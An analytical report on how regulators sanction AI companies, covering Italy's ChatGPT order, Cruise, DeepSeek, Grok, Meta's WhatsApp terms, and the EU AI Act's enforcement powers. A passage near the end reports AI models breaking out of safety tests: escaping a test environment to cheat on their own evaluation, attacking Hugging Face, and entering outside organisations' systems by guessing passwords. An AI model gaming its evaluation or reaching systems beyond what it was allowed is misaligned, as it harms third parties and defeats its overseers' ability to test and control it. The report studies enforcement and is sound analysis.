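On 20 March 2023 a software fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante suspected OpenAI of several GDPR breaches, including failing to tell people how it used their data. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on that data and did not check whether users were children.

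The Garante could act this quickly because the GDPR lets an authority restrict data processing provisionally, and the Garante's own rules let its president sign an urgent order alone. Such an order lapses unless the full board ratifies it within thirty days. This one took effect the day OpenAI received it. The order covered data processing and did not mention closing the chatbot, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked Italian users the next day.

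On 12 April the Garante published its terms for lifting the order in *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to improve its transparency, respect the rights of users and non-users, and establish a legal basis for training on personal data. It restored the service on 28 April, after publishing a fuller privacy notice, adding a form for people who objected to the use of their data in training, and asking users to confirm their age, though a child could still claim to be an adult.

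The Garante took far longer to fine OpenAI, announcing the penalty on 20 December 2024, 21 months after the breach. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported a €15 million fine for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and breaching the principle of transparency. OpenAI called the sum disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue over the relevant period. That implies revenue of less than €1 million, so a month without Italy can't have cost OpenAI much in sales. It probably had more to fear from other European regulators copying the order. They set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the Garante acted.

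The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction alone and did not examine the alleged breaches. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases against it, and OpenAI had set up its main establishment in Ireland in February 2024. If the Garante had imposed its fine within ten months of the order, OpenAI would probably not have had this jurisdictional argument. Bentham's "fresh chances of escape" can therefore include a change of lead regulator.

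The order changed the product within a month, whereas the fine had brought in no money after three years. This is good evidence that an early order can work faster than a fine. It is weaker evidence that an order is more legally sound, because OpenAI found it cheaper to comply than to fight, so no court ever tested the order.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect.

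The DMV said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise staff had met officials the day after the crash. According to the DMV, the staff showed a video that ended at the car's first stop, and the DMV did not receive footage of the dragging until 13 October. Cruise said that it had played the whole video. A law firm that investigated for Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

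Cruise stopped all its driverless operations across the United States two days after California's order suspending its permits, which applied only in that state. It then recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension was not the only reason.

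The fines were small by comparison. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report. California's utilities regulator had already collected $112,500.

Cruise's response shows how much more a regulator can threaten when a company needs its permission to operate. Cruise had to convince the DMV that it was safe before it could carry passengers again without a driver. The Garante, by contrast, had to find a breach of data law to justify stopping a chatbot that had never needed a permit. The Cruise case doesn't show that speed deters better than severity, because the early sanction was also by far the more severe one.

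### DeepSeek in South Korea

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea in January 2025, and the country's Personal Information Protection Commission began asking questions almost at once. DeepSeek accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend downloads of the app, which stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February, so the commission did not have to prove a breach first.

The suspension of DeepSeek downloads was fairly mild. People who already had the app could keep using it, and ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) noted that the website still worked. The commission could only advise existing users not to enter personal information, as Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reported. The measure kept out some new users but did little to incapacitate DeepSeek, which continued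 to receive everyone else's data.

In April the commission found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped. By then DeepSeek had rewritten its privacy policy and published a Korean version, but it had accepted the commission's recommendations only in part, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission obtained its inspection and some of the changes it wanted without a court case.

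Italy got much less from the same company. DeepSeek told the Garante, in reply to its questions, that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante then restricted DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. An urgent order is a weaker threat to a company with no staff, assets or paying customers in the country.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced such images of women who had not consented, and of children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January 2026. It judged their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report the images afterwards. X also restricted image generation on the site to paying subscribers, who could still make such images.

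Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later. On 14 January X announced that it would stop the Grok account on its platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and would block the generation of such images where they were illegal. The Philippines also blocked Grok in mid-January and lifted its block within about a week, after xAI promised changes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that X kept to its commitments.

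X was under other pressure besides the blocks. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general announced one on the day X changed its policy, and several governments had threatened action. X might have changed the feature without any block, and the timing doesn't show which threat mattered most. But complaints had gone on for about two weeks when X changed the feature for all users, only four days after the first country blocked it.

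The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, when the worst of the episode was already over. The slower authorities may still have been useful, because a country that lifts its block in return for a promise needs somebody to check whether the company has kept it. The announced changes did not fully work, and Reuters reporters who tested Grok at the start of February could still sometimes obtain sexualised images of people they had described as unwilling.

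### The competition test for interim measures

On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced new terms for businesses that use WhatsApp to talk to customers. The terms would ban general-purpose chatbots from the service from 15 January 2026, leaving only Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Three competition authorities responded with interim measures. Nobody claimed that the rival chatbots or the terms were dangerous, but these are the only cases here in which authorities applied a well-developed legal test for acting early.

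To impose interim measures in a competition case, the European Commission must establish three things.

- **Apparent infringement.** The company must "at first sight" have broken competition law. The Commission needs solid evidence, but does not yet have to prove the case.
- **Urgency.** Protection must be needed before the investigation can end.
- **Serious and irreparable harm.** The harm must be to competition in the market, so one rival's lost sales are not enough, and a final decision must come too late to repair it.

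According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta's apparent infringement was using a dominant position in messaging to shut rivals out of a channel that it had built for outside businesses and previously left open to those rivals. The Commission considered the matter urgent because smaller companies could still challenge large ones in the young market for AI assistants. If users settled on Meta AI, a ruling for the rivals several years later would not bring those users back.

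The Court of Justice recognised the Commission's power to impose interim measures in 1980, in a case brought by the British camera shop Camera Care, although the regulation then in force did not mention it. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to license its map of German sales areas to competitors. According to Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026), a court suspended that order, and the Commission did not impose interim measures again until 2019.

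In 2019 the European Commission ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop enforcing contracts that tied customers to its products. Broadcom offered binding commitments the next year, and the Commission closed the case without a fine. The WhatsApp order was only the second urgent order under the current regulation, which dates from 2003.

The Commission was cautious about interim orders for several reasons. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants?* (2026) cites the high burden of proof. An interim case also needs its own procedure, with formal objections, a written reply and usually a hearing, while the same officials are trying to finish the main investigation. The company can then appeal against both the interim and final decisions. The Commission had already lost the IMS Health order in court, so it was reasonable to put that effort into the main case.

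Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, made the opposing argument in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). She said that authorities had sometimes acted too slowly in earlier technology markets, where dominant companies became so entrenched that nobody could challenge them. She added that the Commission would use interim measures again in similar circumstances.

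### Three orders over WhatsApp

Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta, so it could add the new terms to that case on 25 November 2025. It ordered Meta to suspend them on 24 December, before the ban took full effect, according to its announcement, *Meta AI* (2025). Meta complied by exempting phone numbers with Italy's country code, according to Storyboard18's *Meta exempts Italy from WhatsApp AI chatbot restrictions after regulator steps in*. The ban went ahead almost everywhere else in January.

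In Brazil, two chatbot companies, Luzia and Zapia, complained to CADE, the competition authority, on 21 November 2025. CADE issued its order 52 days later, on 12 January 2026, and a federal court suspended it ten days after that (Digital Policy Alert, *Federal District Court suspended Administrative Council for Economic Defense preventive measure*, 2026). Meta argued that chatbots could overload its systems and that their makers did not depend on WhatsApp. On 4 March, CADE's tribunal unanimously rejected Meta's appeal, finding that the order only preserved the situation that existed before the new terms and would not seriously harm the company.

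Meta let the chatbots in, but from 11 March it billed AI companies in Brazil $0.0625 for each message their chatbots sent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update* (2026). A user who received ten replies a day would cost the chatbot's maker about $19 a month, roughly what many AI companies charge for a paid subscription. In April CADE decided that the charge broke the order, because it could keep rivals out as effectively as the ban had, and confirmed a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complied. Meta replied that the order did not forbid charging.

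The Commission was much slower. It opened its investigation on 4 December 2025 and sent Meta its objections in February. Meta then announced that it would readmit rivals for a fee, so the Commission had to write new objections to the fee. It issued these on 15 April and held a hearing on 5 May, as PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026) reports. The Commission issued its order on 9 June, six months after the case opened and almost five after the ban began. The order gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the old terms.

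According to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), Meta charged chatbot makers in Italy from 16 February and in the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) from 11 March. It stopped charging throughout the area on 13 May, eight days after the hearing and 27 days before the order. Hancock (2026), in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, reported that Meta had offered free access for a month, so the order probably made a temporary concession lasting.

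Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May (2026), the law firm advising it. The order still applies and will last until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. The Commission published its full decision in October. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fees had restored real access.

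Some rivals had left WhatsApp by the time the order came. OpenAI had sent its WhatsApp users, more than 50 million by its own count, to the ChatGPT app, and Microsoft had announced the end of its Copilot chatbot on WhatsApp. Neither had confirmed a return when WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* (2026) reported on the order. Large companies with their own apps may not need WhatsApp, but their departure is also the kind of harm that counts as irreparable under the test.

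### Compliance is visible, deterrence mostly is not

In every case the company changed something, usually within weeks. A fine of similar size would probably not have worked as quickly, since the companies in the previous section mostly changed their conduct at a deadline, not when the fine arrived. Stopping a service gives the company a reason to negotiate every day until the service returns.

Much of the benefit of these orders came from incapacitation rather than deterrence. Italians could not give ChatGPT their data for 29 days, and Cruise's driverless taxis could not hit anyone while they were off the road. The changes that followed were also conditions for restoring service, so they don't show what OpenAI or Meta would do next time if they didn't expect an order.

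Evidence of general deterrence, meaning the effect of an order on companies that did not receive it, is mixed. In February 2023 the Garante blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, partly because it had no way of checking users' ages. Eight weeks later the regulator found that OpenAI had no age checks either. DeepSeek launched two years after that with data practices that alarmed regulators in several countries. On the other hand, Google left out the EU when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023, a few weeks after the ChatGPT order, and launched there in July after talks with the Irish regulator. Google may have been responding to OpenAI's experience or to the Irish regulator's own questions.

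Meta's conduct over WhatsApp is a clearer test, because the same company faced the same issue in one country after another. Meta still allows rival assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it to. It added Türkiye on 15 October 2026, exactly a year after introducing the ban, which brought the list to 32 countries. The orders in Italy, Brazil and the EU did not persuade Meta to drop the policy elsewhere. Because Meta can switch the policy on and off by country code, each order changes what it stands to gain from the policy only in the market the order covers.

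### Narrow fixes

Companies tended to change as little as the order let them. Meta replaced a ban with a fee, X at first limited the image tool to subscribers, and OpenAI responded to a demand about children by asking users about their age, which a child could answer falsely. The regulator then had to decide whether the change was enough, which can take as long as the original decision. About six weeks passed between Meta's offer of paid access in early March and the Commission's new objections in April.

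The form of the order mattered. The Commission told Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, "notably free of charge", which left little room for another substitute. CADE's first order suspended the new terms, so Meta could at least argue that a fee complied with it. It is also easier to check whether a company has restored an earlier position than whether it has met a standard such as adequate safeguards. An order to restore the previous version of an AI model would have the same advantage, but only while the company still had that version ready to run, and only if the hazard first appeared in its replacement.

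### Orders that failed or may have been wrong

Users could get around several of the measures. Anyone in South Korea could open DeepSeek's website, and people in Malaysia could reach Grok through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* argues that such workarounds make software hard to ban. They are a serious problem when a few determined people want help with a cyberattack, but less so when the danger is careless mass use, because most people will not take the trouble. To stop determined users, an order has to make the company switch the model off or add safeguards for everyone, as X eventually did with its image tool.

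Courts suspended two of the orders described here, the one against IMS Health in 2001 and the one against Meta in Brazil in 2026. Neither court ruled that the company had obeyed competition law, only that the order should not apply while the case was pending. CADE's order against Meta later came back into force, and the Commission withdrew its order against IMS Health in 2003.

Most cases against AI companies ended in an agreement before anyone tested the evidence. No final ruling has found any of the companies innocent, but that is only weak evidence that the regulators were right. Companies with little at stake in a country will often comply with a mistaken order because fighting it costs more. The record therefore can't show how often orders are wrongful, and a regulator may never lose simply because it chooses companies that settle.

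Mistaken orders would also be hard to put right. If Meta wins its appeal in 2028, it will have carried its rivals' messages free for about two years. People in Italy who used ChatGPT for work lost it for a month. OpenAI offered refunds to those who had bought a subscription that March, but these did not make up for the lost work. The Commission tried to limit such harm by asking Meta only to resume what it had been doing until January. A regulator that orders a new AI model off the market soon after launch can similarly argue that customers were managing without it a few weeks earlier. That argument no longer holds after a year, since businesses will have built products on the model.

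### The advantage of a large market

Meta's treatment of Brazil and Europe comes closest to a controlled comparison. Authorities in both places objected to the same fee and said it amounted to a ban. Meta's price list of 15 October 2026 shows free access throughout the European Economic Area but a charge still in place in Brazil, six months after CADE confirmed the daily fine.

CADE's fine comes to roughly $50,000 a day, which Meta would recover from about 800,000 chatbot messages. The Commission could have charged up to 5% of average daily turnover for disobeying its order. For a company with annual turnover of about $200 billion, that is about $27 million a day, more than 500 times CADE's fine. The Commission could also have imposed a single fine of up to 10% of annual turnover.

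The size of the threat is the most obvious explanation, and it suggests that severity matters a good deal to whether a company obeys a fast order. But Meta may also have expected to win in the Brazilian courts, which had already sided with it once, and it stopped charging in Europe before any European penalty could apply. Italy's record does not fit a simple rule about size either. Italy, a medium-sized country, secured changes from OpenAI within a month and kept WhatsApp open to rivals months before the Commission acted, although Meta later charged for access there too. In both cases Italy acted first within a much larger bloc, and a company that defied it risked facing the same demand from the other members.

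## What AI laws allow, how fast and how much

The authorities that stopped ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Malaysia relied on data protection and communications law. Regulators now also have laws written for AI. Of these, the European Union's AI Act gives them the widest range of powers. National authorities enforce part of the Act and the Commission's AI Office enforces the rest. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) calls this arrangement hybrid.

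The regulator's powers depend on whether it is dealing with a model or a system. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product built on one, such as ChatGPT, which is built on OpenAI's models.

### Requests, evaluations and measures for models

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers over providers of general-purpose models, all backed by the threat of a fine and designed for use in ascending order. The AI Office can request information (Article 91), evaluate the model itself (Article 92), and request that the provider change, restrict or withdraw it (Article 93).

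An information request is the quickest step, because the office can send one without suspecting a breach. Commentaries disagree about the fine for ignoring it. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that do not answer or that refuse access to a model. But the law's text, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, sets a single ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for every kind of violation by a model provider. The 1% figure appears in Article 99, for misleading information about AI systems, and this may explain the confusion.

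The actual text sets the same maximum fine for refusing to answer questions about a missing safety evaluation as for the missing evaluation itself. If Christoph's figures were right, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk €300 million for the missing evaluation but only €100 million for refusing to answer, so a company with something to hide would risk less by staying silent.

Evaluations take longer to start. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before evaluating a model. The office can then evaluate the model to check compliance, if the information it already has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel.

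Once an evaluation begins, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, allows the office to demand a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The office can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This makes the tests somewhat unpredictable, like HOPE's random drug tests, because the company can't learn in advance which dangerous requests to block.

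Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission take a model off the market, and oddly it sets fewer conditions for this than for demanding new safeguards. The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the text published by the Commission requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, given how much a withdrawal costs.

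A provider that refuses one of these demands, which the law calls requests, risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover. The provider normally has at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect, under general EU product safety rules that the AI Act applies to model providers. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

### Orders before a finding of infringement

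The new proceedings regulation gives the Commission the clearest power to act early. Before opening a formal case, the Commission can order interim measures against a model provider, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an apparent infringement of the AI Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

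This test is close to the one the Commission applied to Meta's WhatsApp terms, but slightly easier to meet, because the damage need only be serious, not irreparable. It still requires an apparent breach, so it would not cover a provider that had followed every rule but still released a dangerous model.

The Commission's power to order interim measures against AI models has a weak legal basis, because the AI Act does not mention such measures. The Commission introduced them under a provision that lets it adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and a provider could argue that a ban on its model is neither. The Commission's best reply may be the Camera Care ruling, which accepted the same power in competition cases although the regulation did not explicitly grant it. Still, the first company to receive such an order would have a reasonable argument for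 asking a court to suspend it.

The regulation provides for interim measures "before opening proceedings", so, read literally, it doesn't allow them once a formal case has begun. The Commission could still use Article 93 at that stage, but an office that suspects a dangerous breach should probably decide before opening a case whether it wants an interim order.

The penalty for disobeying an interim order is unclear. Article 101 allows fines on model providers for breaking the Act, mishandling an information request, refusing a measure under Article 93 or denying access for an evaluation, but it does not list disobeying an interim order. The Commission could avoid the problem by making the same demand under Article 93 or by fining the provider for the original breach.

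The law also does not provide daily penalties for model providers. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, and the proceedings regulation mentions one in its time limits, but neither gives the Commission the power to impose one. The wording looks like a leftover from another law.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion earns €5 million a day from a model and ignores a request to withdraw it. After 60 days, it has earned €300 million, which equals the maximum fine. Every later day is profitable unless the Commission can fine it again for continuing, and the text is unclear on whether it can. Lost customers and the prospect of further fines would still give most companies a reason to obey.

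### How large the fines can be

Article 99 sets the ceilings for AI systems. The amended text in *Chapter XII* of the Act has three levels.

| Violation involving an AI system | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| A practice that the Act bans | €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Most other duties | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5m or 1% of worldwide turnover |

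For small companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a yearly turnover of €10 million that breaks an ordinary duty for AI systems therefore faces at most €300,000. Article 101 has no such exception, so the same start-up could in theory owe €15 million for a violation involving a model, more than its turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a penalty near that figure is unlikely.

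The two articles also differ on what the regulator must consider. For systems, the list includes the money the company gained or saved through the violation. For models, it covers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made, but not the gain. The Commission can probably still count the gain as part of gravity. But leaving it out of the text is a weakness, because Atkinson found that some American polluters profited even after paying penalties under a policy that required the regulator to consider their gains.

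A fine on a model provider also requires proof that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Article 93 does not require such proof for an order to change or withdraw a model, which is another reason orders can come sooner.

### Stronger powers over chatbots and other systems

The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. It did the same for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and regulated products. Most well-known chatbots belong to at least one of these groups.

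Articles 75a to 75d give the office stronger powers than it has over models. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, if necessary with help from the police and permission from a national judge. They can also order a company to retain data, so the office could have a chatbot's logs preserved long before it could prove a violation.

Under *Article 75c*, the office can also impose daily penalties before a case ends, to enforce an information decision, an inspection, a corrective action or a binding commitment. The ceiling for each day is "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". The sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover. Read literally, the text could allow 5% of a whole year's turnover every day, which would bankrupt any company within weeks.

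At that rate, the payments reach 3% of annual turnover, the maximum fine for most violations, after 219 days. The law sets no limit on the total, so a company that did not comply for two years would owe 10% of a year's turnover, plus any fine.

The office can also make a company's commitments binding. If the company breaks them, it risks a fine or daily penalties, and the office can reopen the case. For models, binding commitments exist only for those that pose systemic risks. If a model provider breaks one, the Commission can reopen the case, but the AI Act does not list the breach as a separate ground for a fine.

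Most orders about AI systems require a finding of non-compliance, but not a final decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that suspects a system of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it orders the provider to fix or withdraw it within at most 15 working days. If the provider does not comply, the authority provisionally bans the system in that country.

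The authority has already decided that the system broke the law when it imposes the ban. The ban is provisional because other governments and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the violation involves a prohibited practice. The AI Office has the powers of a national authority for the systems it supervises, so it can apparently use the same procedure. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, Article 82 also lets authorities demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

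These powers apply to fairly few duties so far, because the amending regulation delayed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The bans are already in force, and since 2 December 2026 they have covered systems that create sexualised images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The episode with Grok would now expose the provider to a fine of up to 7% of turnover, and relying mainly on users to report the images would probably not count as a reasonable measure.

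Centralising these cases in Brussels may make them slower. If a national authority suspects that a chatbot supervised by the AI Office breaks the rules, it has to ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Italy's data protection authority could still stop ChatGPT within days under data protection law, but a national AI regulator could not do the same under the AI Act.

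### The shortest route to a fine

Before fining a model provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. The provider can see the file, but only its outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted documents. They have a week to ask for more material, and a dispute over business secrets adds at least two weeks.

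The procedure could therefore take little more than a month or two from preliminary findings to a fine. In the X case under the Digital Services Act, that stage took about 17 months. The legal minimum accounts for very little of the delay, which comes mostly from gathering evidence, drafting a decision that can survive an appeal, and setting priorities among cases. The regulation also sets no deadline for the Commission to send its preliminary findings or to decide after receiving the reply.

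The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, but each information request, evaluation request, invitation to a formal dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts that period. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court. After a fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

The Commission is preparing similar rules for AI systems. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the draft lists six steps that restart the five-year period for fines, also with a ten-year limit. A public consultation closed on 9 November 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

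Restarting the limitation period protects the certainty of sanctions by making it harder for a company to escape a fine by answering slowly. But it also reduces the pressure on the Commission to finish. A fine imposed nine years after a violation could be lawful, and for a company earning a 10% annual return, it would count only about 42% as much in the original decision as an immediate fine.

### The AI Office's first four months

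According to Mätzler, the information requests of 24 August 2026 covered the general duties of model providers, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The office called each request a "simple request for information". For AI systems, answering a simple request is voluntary under the law, although a misleading reply can lead to a fine. Article 101 makes no such exception for models, so a model provider would be unwise to assume that answering is voluntary.

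The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may do more for certainty than routine questionnaires.

Agents that broke out of safety tests were a harder case. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet so they could cheat on their own evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing passwords (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

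OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

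In early December the Commission was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could begin that month, although *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision might slip to January. Either date would be at least four months after the powers began and five after the attack on Hugging Face. If the cases took as long as the one against X, any fines would come around the end of 2028.

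The fines are also uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the difficulty is whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test environment. The Act's scope clause, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refers to providers who place models on the EU market. A company could argue that an internal test is not a release, especially if the model is not yet for sale.

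The Commission can reasonably reply that some duties begin before release, since a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. Providers must also assess and reduce their models' systemic risks, and if a model attacks other companies during testing, that is some evidence of how well its provider did both. The argument is easier to make for a model that was already on the market when the incident happened, as OpenAI's flagship Sol appears to have been.

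Another problem is that the duties applied from August 2025 but the enforcement powers only from August 2026, as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains. The attack on Hugging Face fell between those dates, so the companies could object to a fine for something that happened before anyone could impose one. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that inadequate safeguards persisted after its powers began on 2 August.

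The office has few people for this work. Stan counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models, and Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. The office can make companies pay the costs of cases in which they broke the rules for AI systems, which should help with funding. Fines go into the general EU budget, so the office does not benefit directly from them.

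The Commission also describes technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss safety practices with providers, as "a first tool of choice", and reserves its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. It said it would continue the dialogues after August and possibly intensify them. This is a sensible way to learn about a new industry and may fix some problems within weeks. But the paper mills studied by Shimshack and Ward did not respond to formal notices without fines, and a company has even less reason to fear a conversation unless it believes an order or a fine could follow.

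Providers that have signed the office's code of practice can expect more trust from it, while those that have not can expect more requests for information. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent provider that has not signed. A company outside the code therefore faces a higher chance of scrutiny, even though the maximum fine is the same.

### American laws and commitments

American states have chosen much smaller sanctions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

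A company with annual revenue of $10 billion earns more than $1 million, the fine for a violation of SB 53, every hour. It would take 300 such fines to match the 3% of revenue that the EU could impose. SB 53 also doesn't let the state withdraw a model. The law adds to deterrence mainly by making sanctions more certain, because its reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections make violations harder to hide.

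New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like the fines for American polluters, these penalties escalate, but large developers would hardly notice them. The requirements are due to apply from January 2027. A federal bill of September 2026 proposes daily penalties, which would at least keep growing while a violation continued.

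At the federal level, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. Auditors could make violations easier to detect, but because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses the deadline faces embarrassment and political pressure rather than a fine.

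### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to stop or correct a violation, but the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Brazil fined Meta more than twice that amount per day, and Meta kept charging rival chatbots there anyway. The Korean government also promised not to fine companies for at least the first year. A foreign developer might still comply to protect its Korean business, as DeepSeek did when South Korea's privacy regulator recommended that it suspend downloads.

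China controls generative AI mainly before release. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering them to the public. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Fines matter less, although the maximum under the Cybersecurity Law rose to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, in January 2026.

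A provider in China therefore resembles Cruise, which could not carry passengers without the regulator's permission. A refusal immediately blocks the company's launch, so the sanction is quick and severe. But the assessment gives much weight to political content, and passing it is not good evidence that a model is safe in other respects.

### The powers compared

The table uses "turnover" for a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

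| Power | Earliest use | Maximum sum | Use or status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: information request to a model provider | At any time | €15m or 3% of turnover for refusing or misleading | Requests since 24 August, including to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| EU: evaluation of a model | After consulting the AI Board | €15m or 3% for refusing access | None reported |
| EU: interim order against a model | On an apparent breach, before a formal case | No specific fine for disobeying | None reported |
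| EU: request to change or withdraw a model | After at least ten working days for comments, or sooner if urgent | €15m or 3% | None reported |
| EU: fine on a model provider | At least 21 days after preliminary findings | €15m or 3% | None; first cases may open in December or January |
| EU: order to fix or withdraw an AI system | After a finding of non-compliance, with up to 15 working days to obey | €15m or 3%; €35m or 7% for banned practices | None reported |
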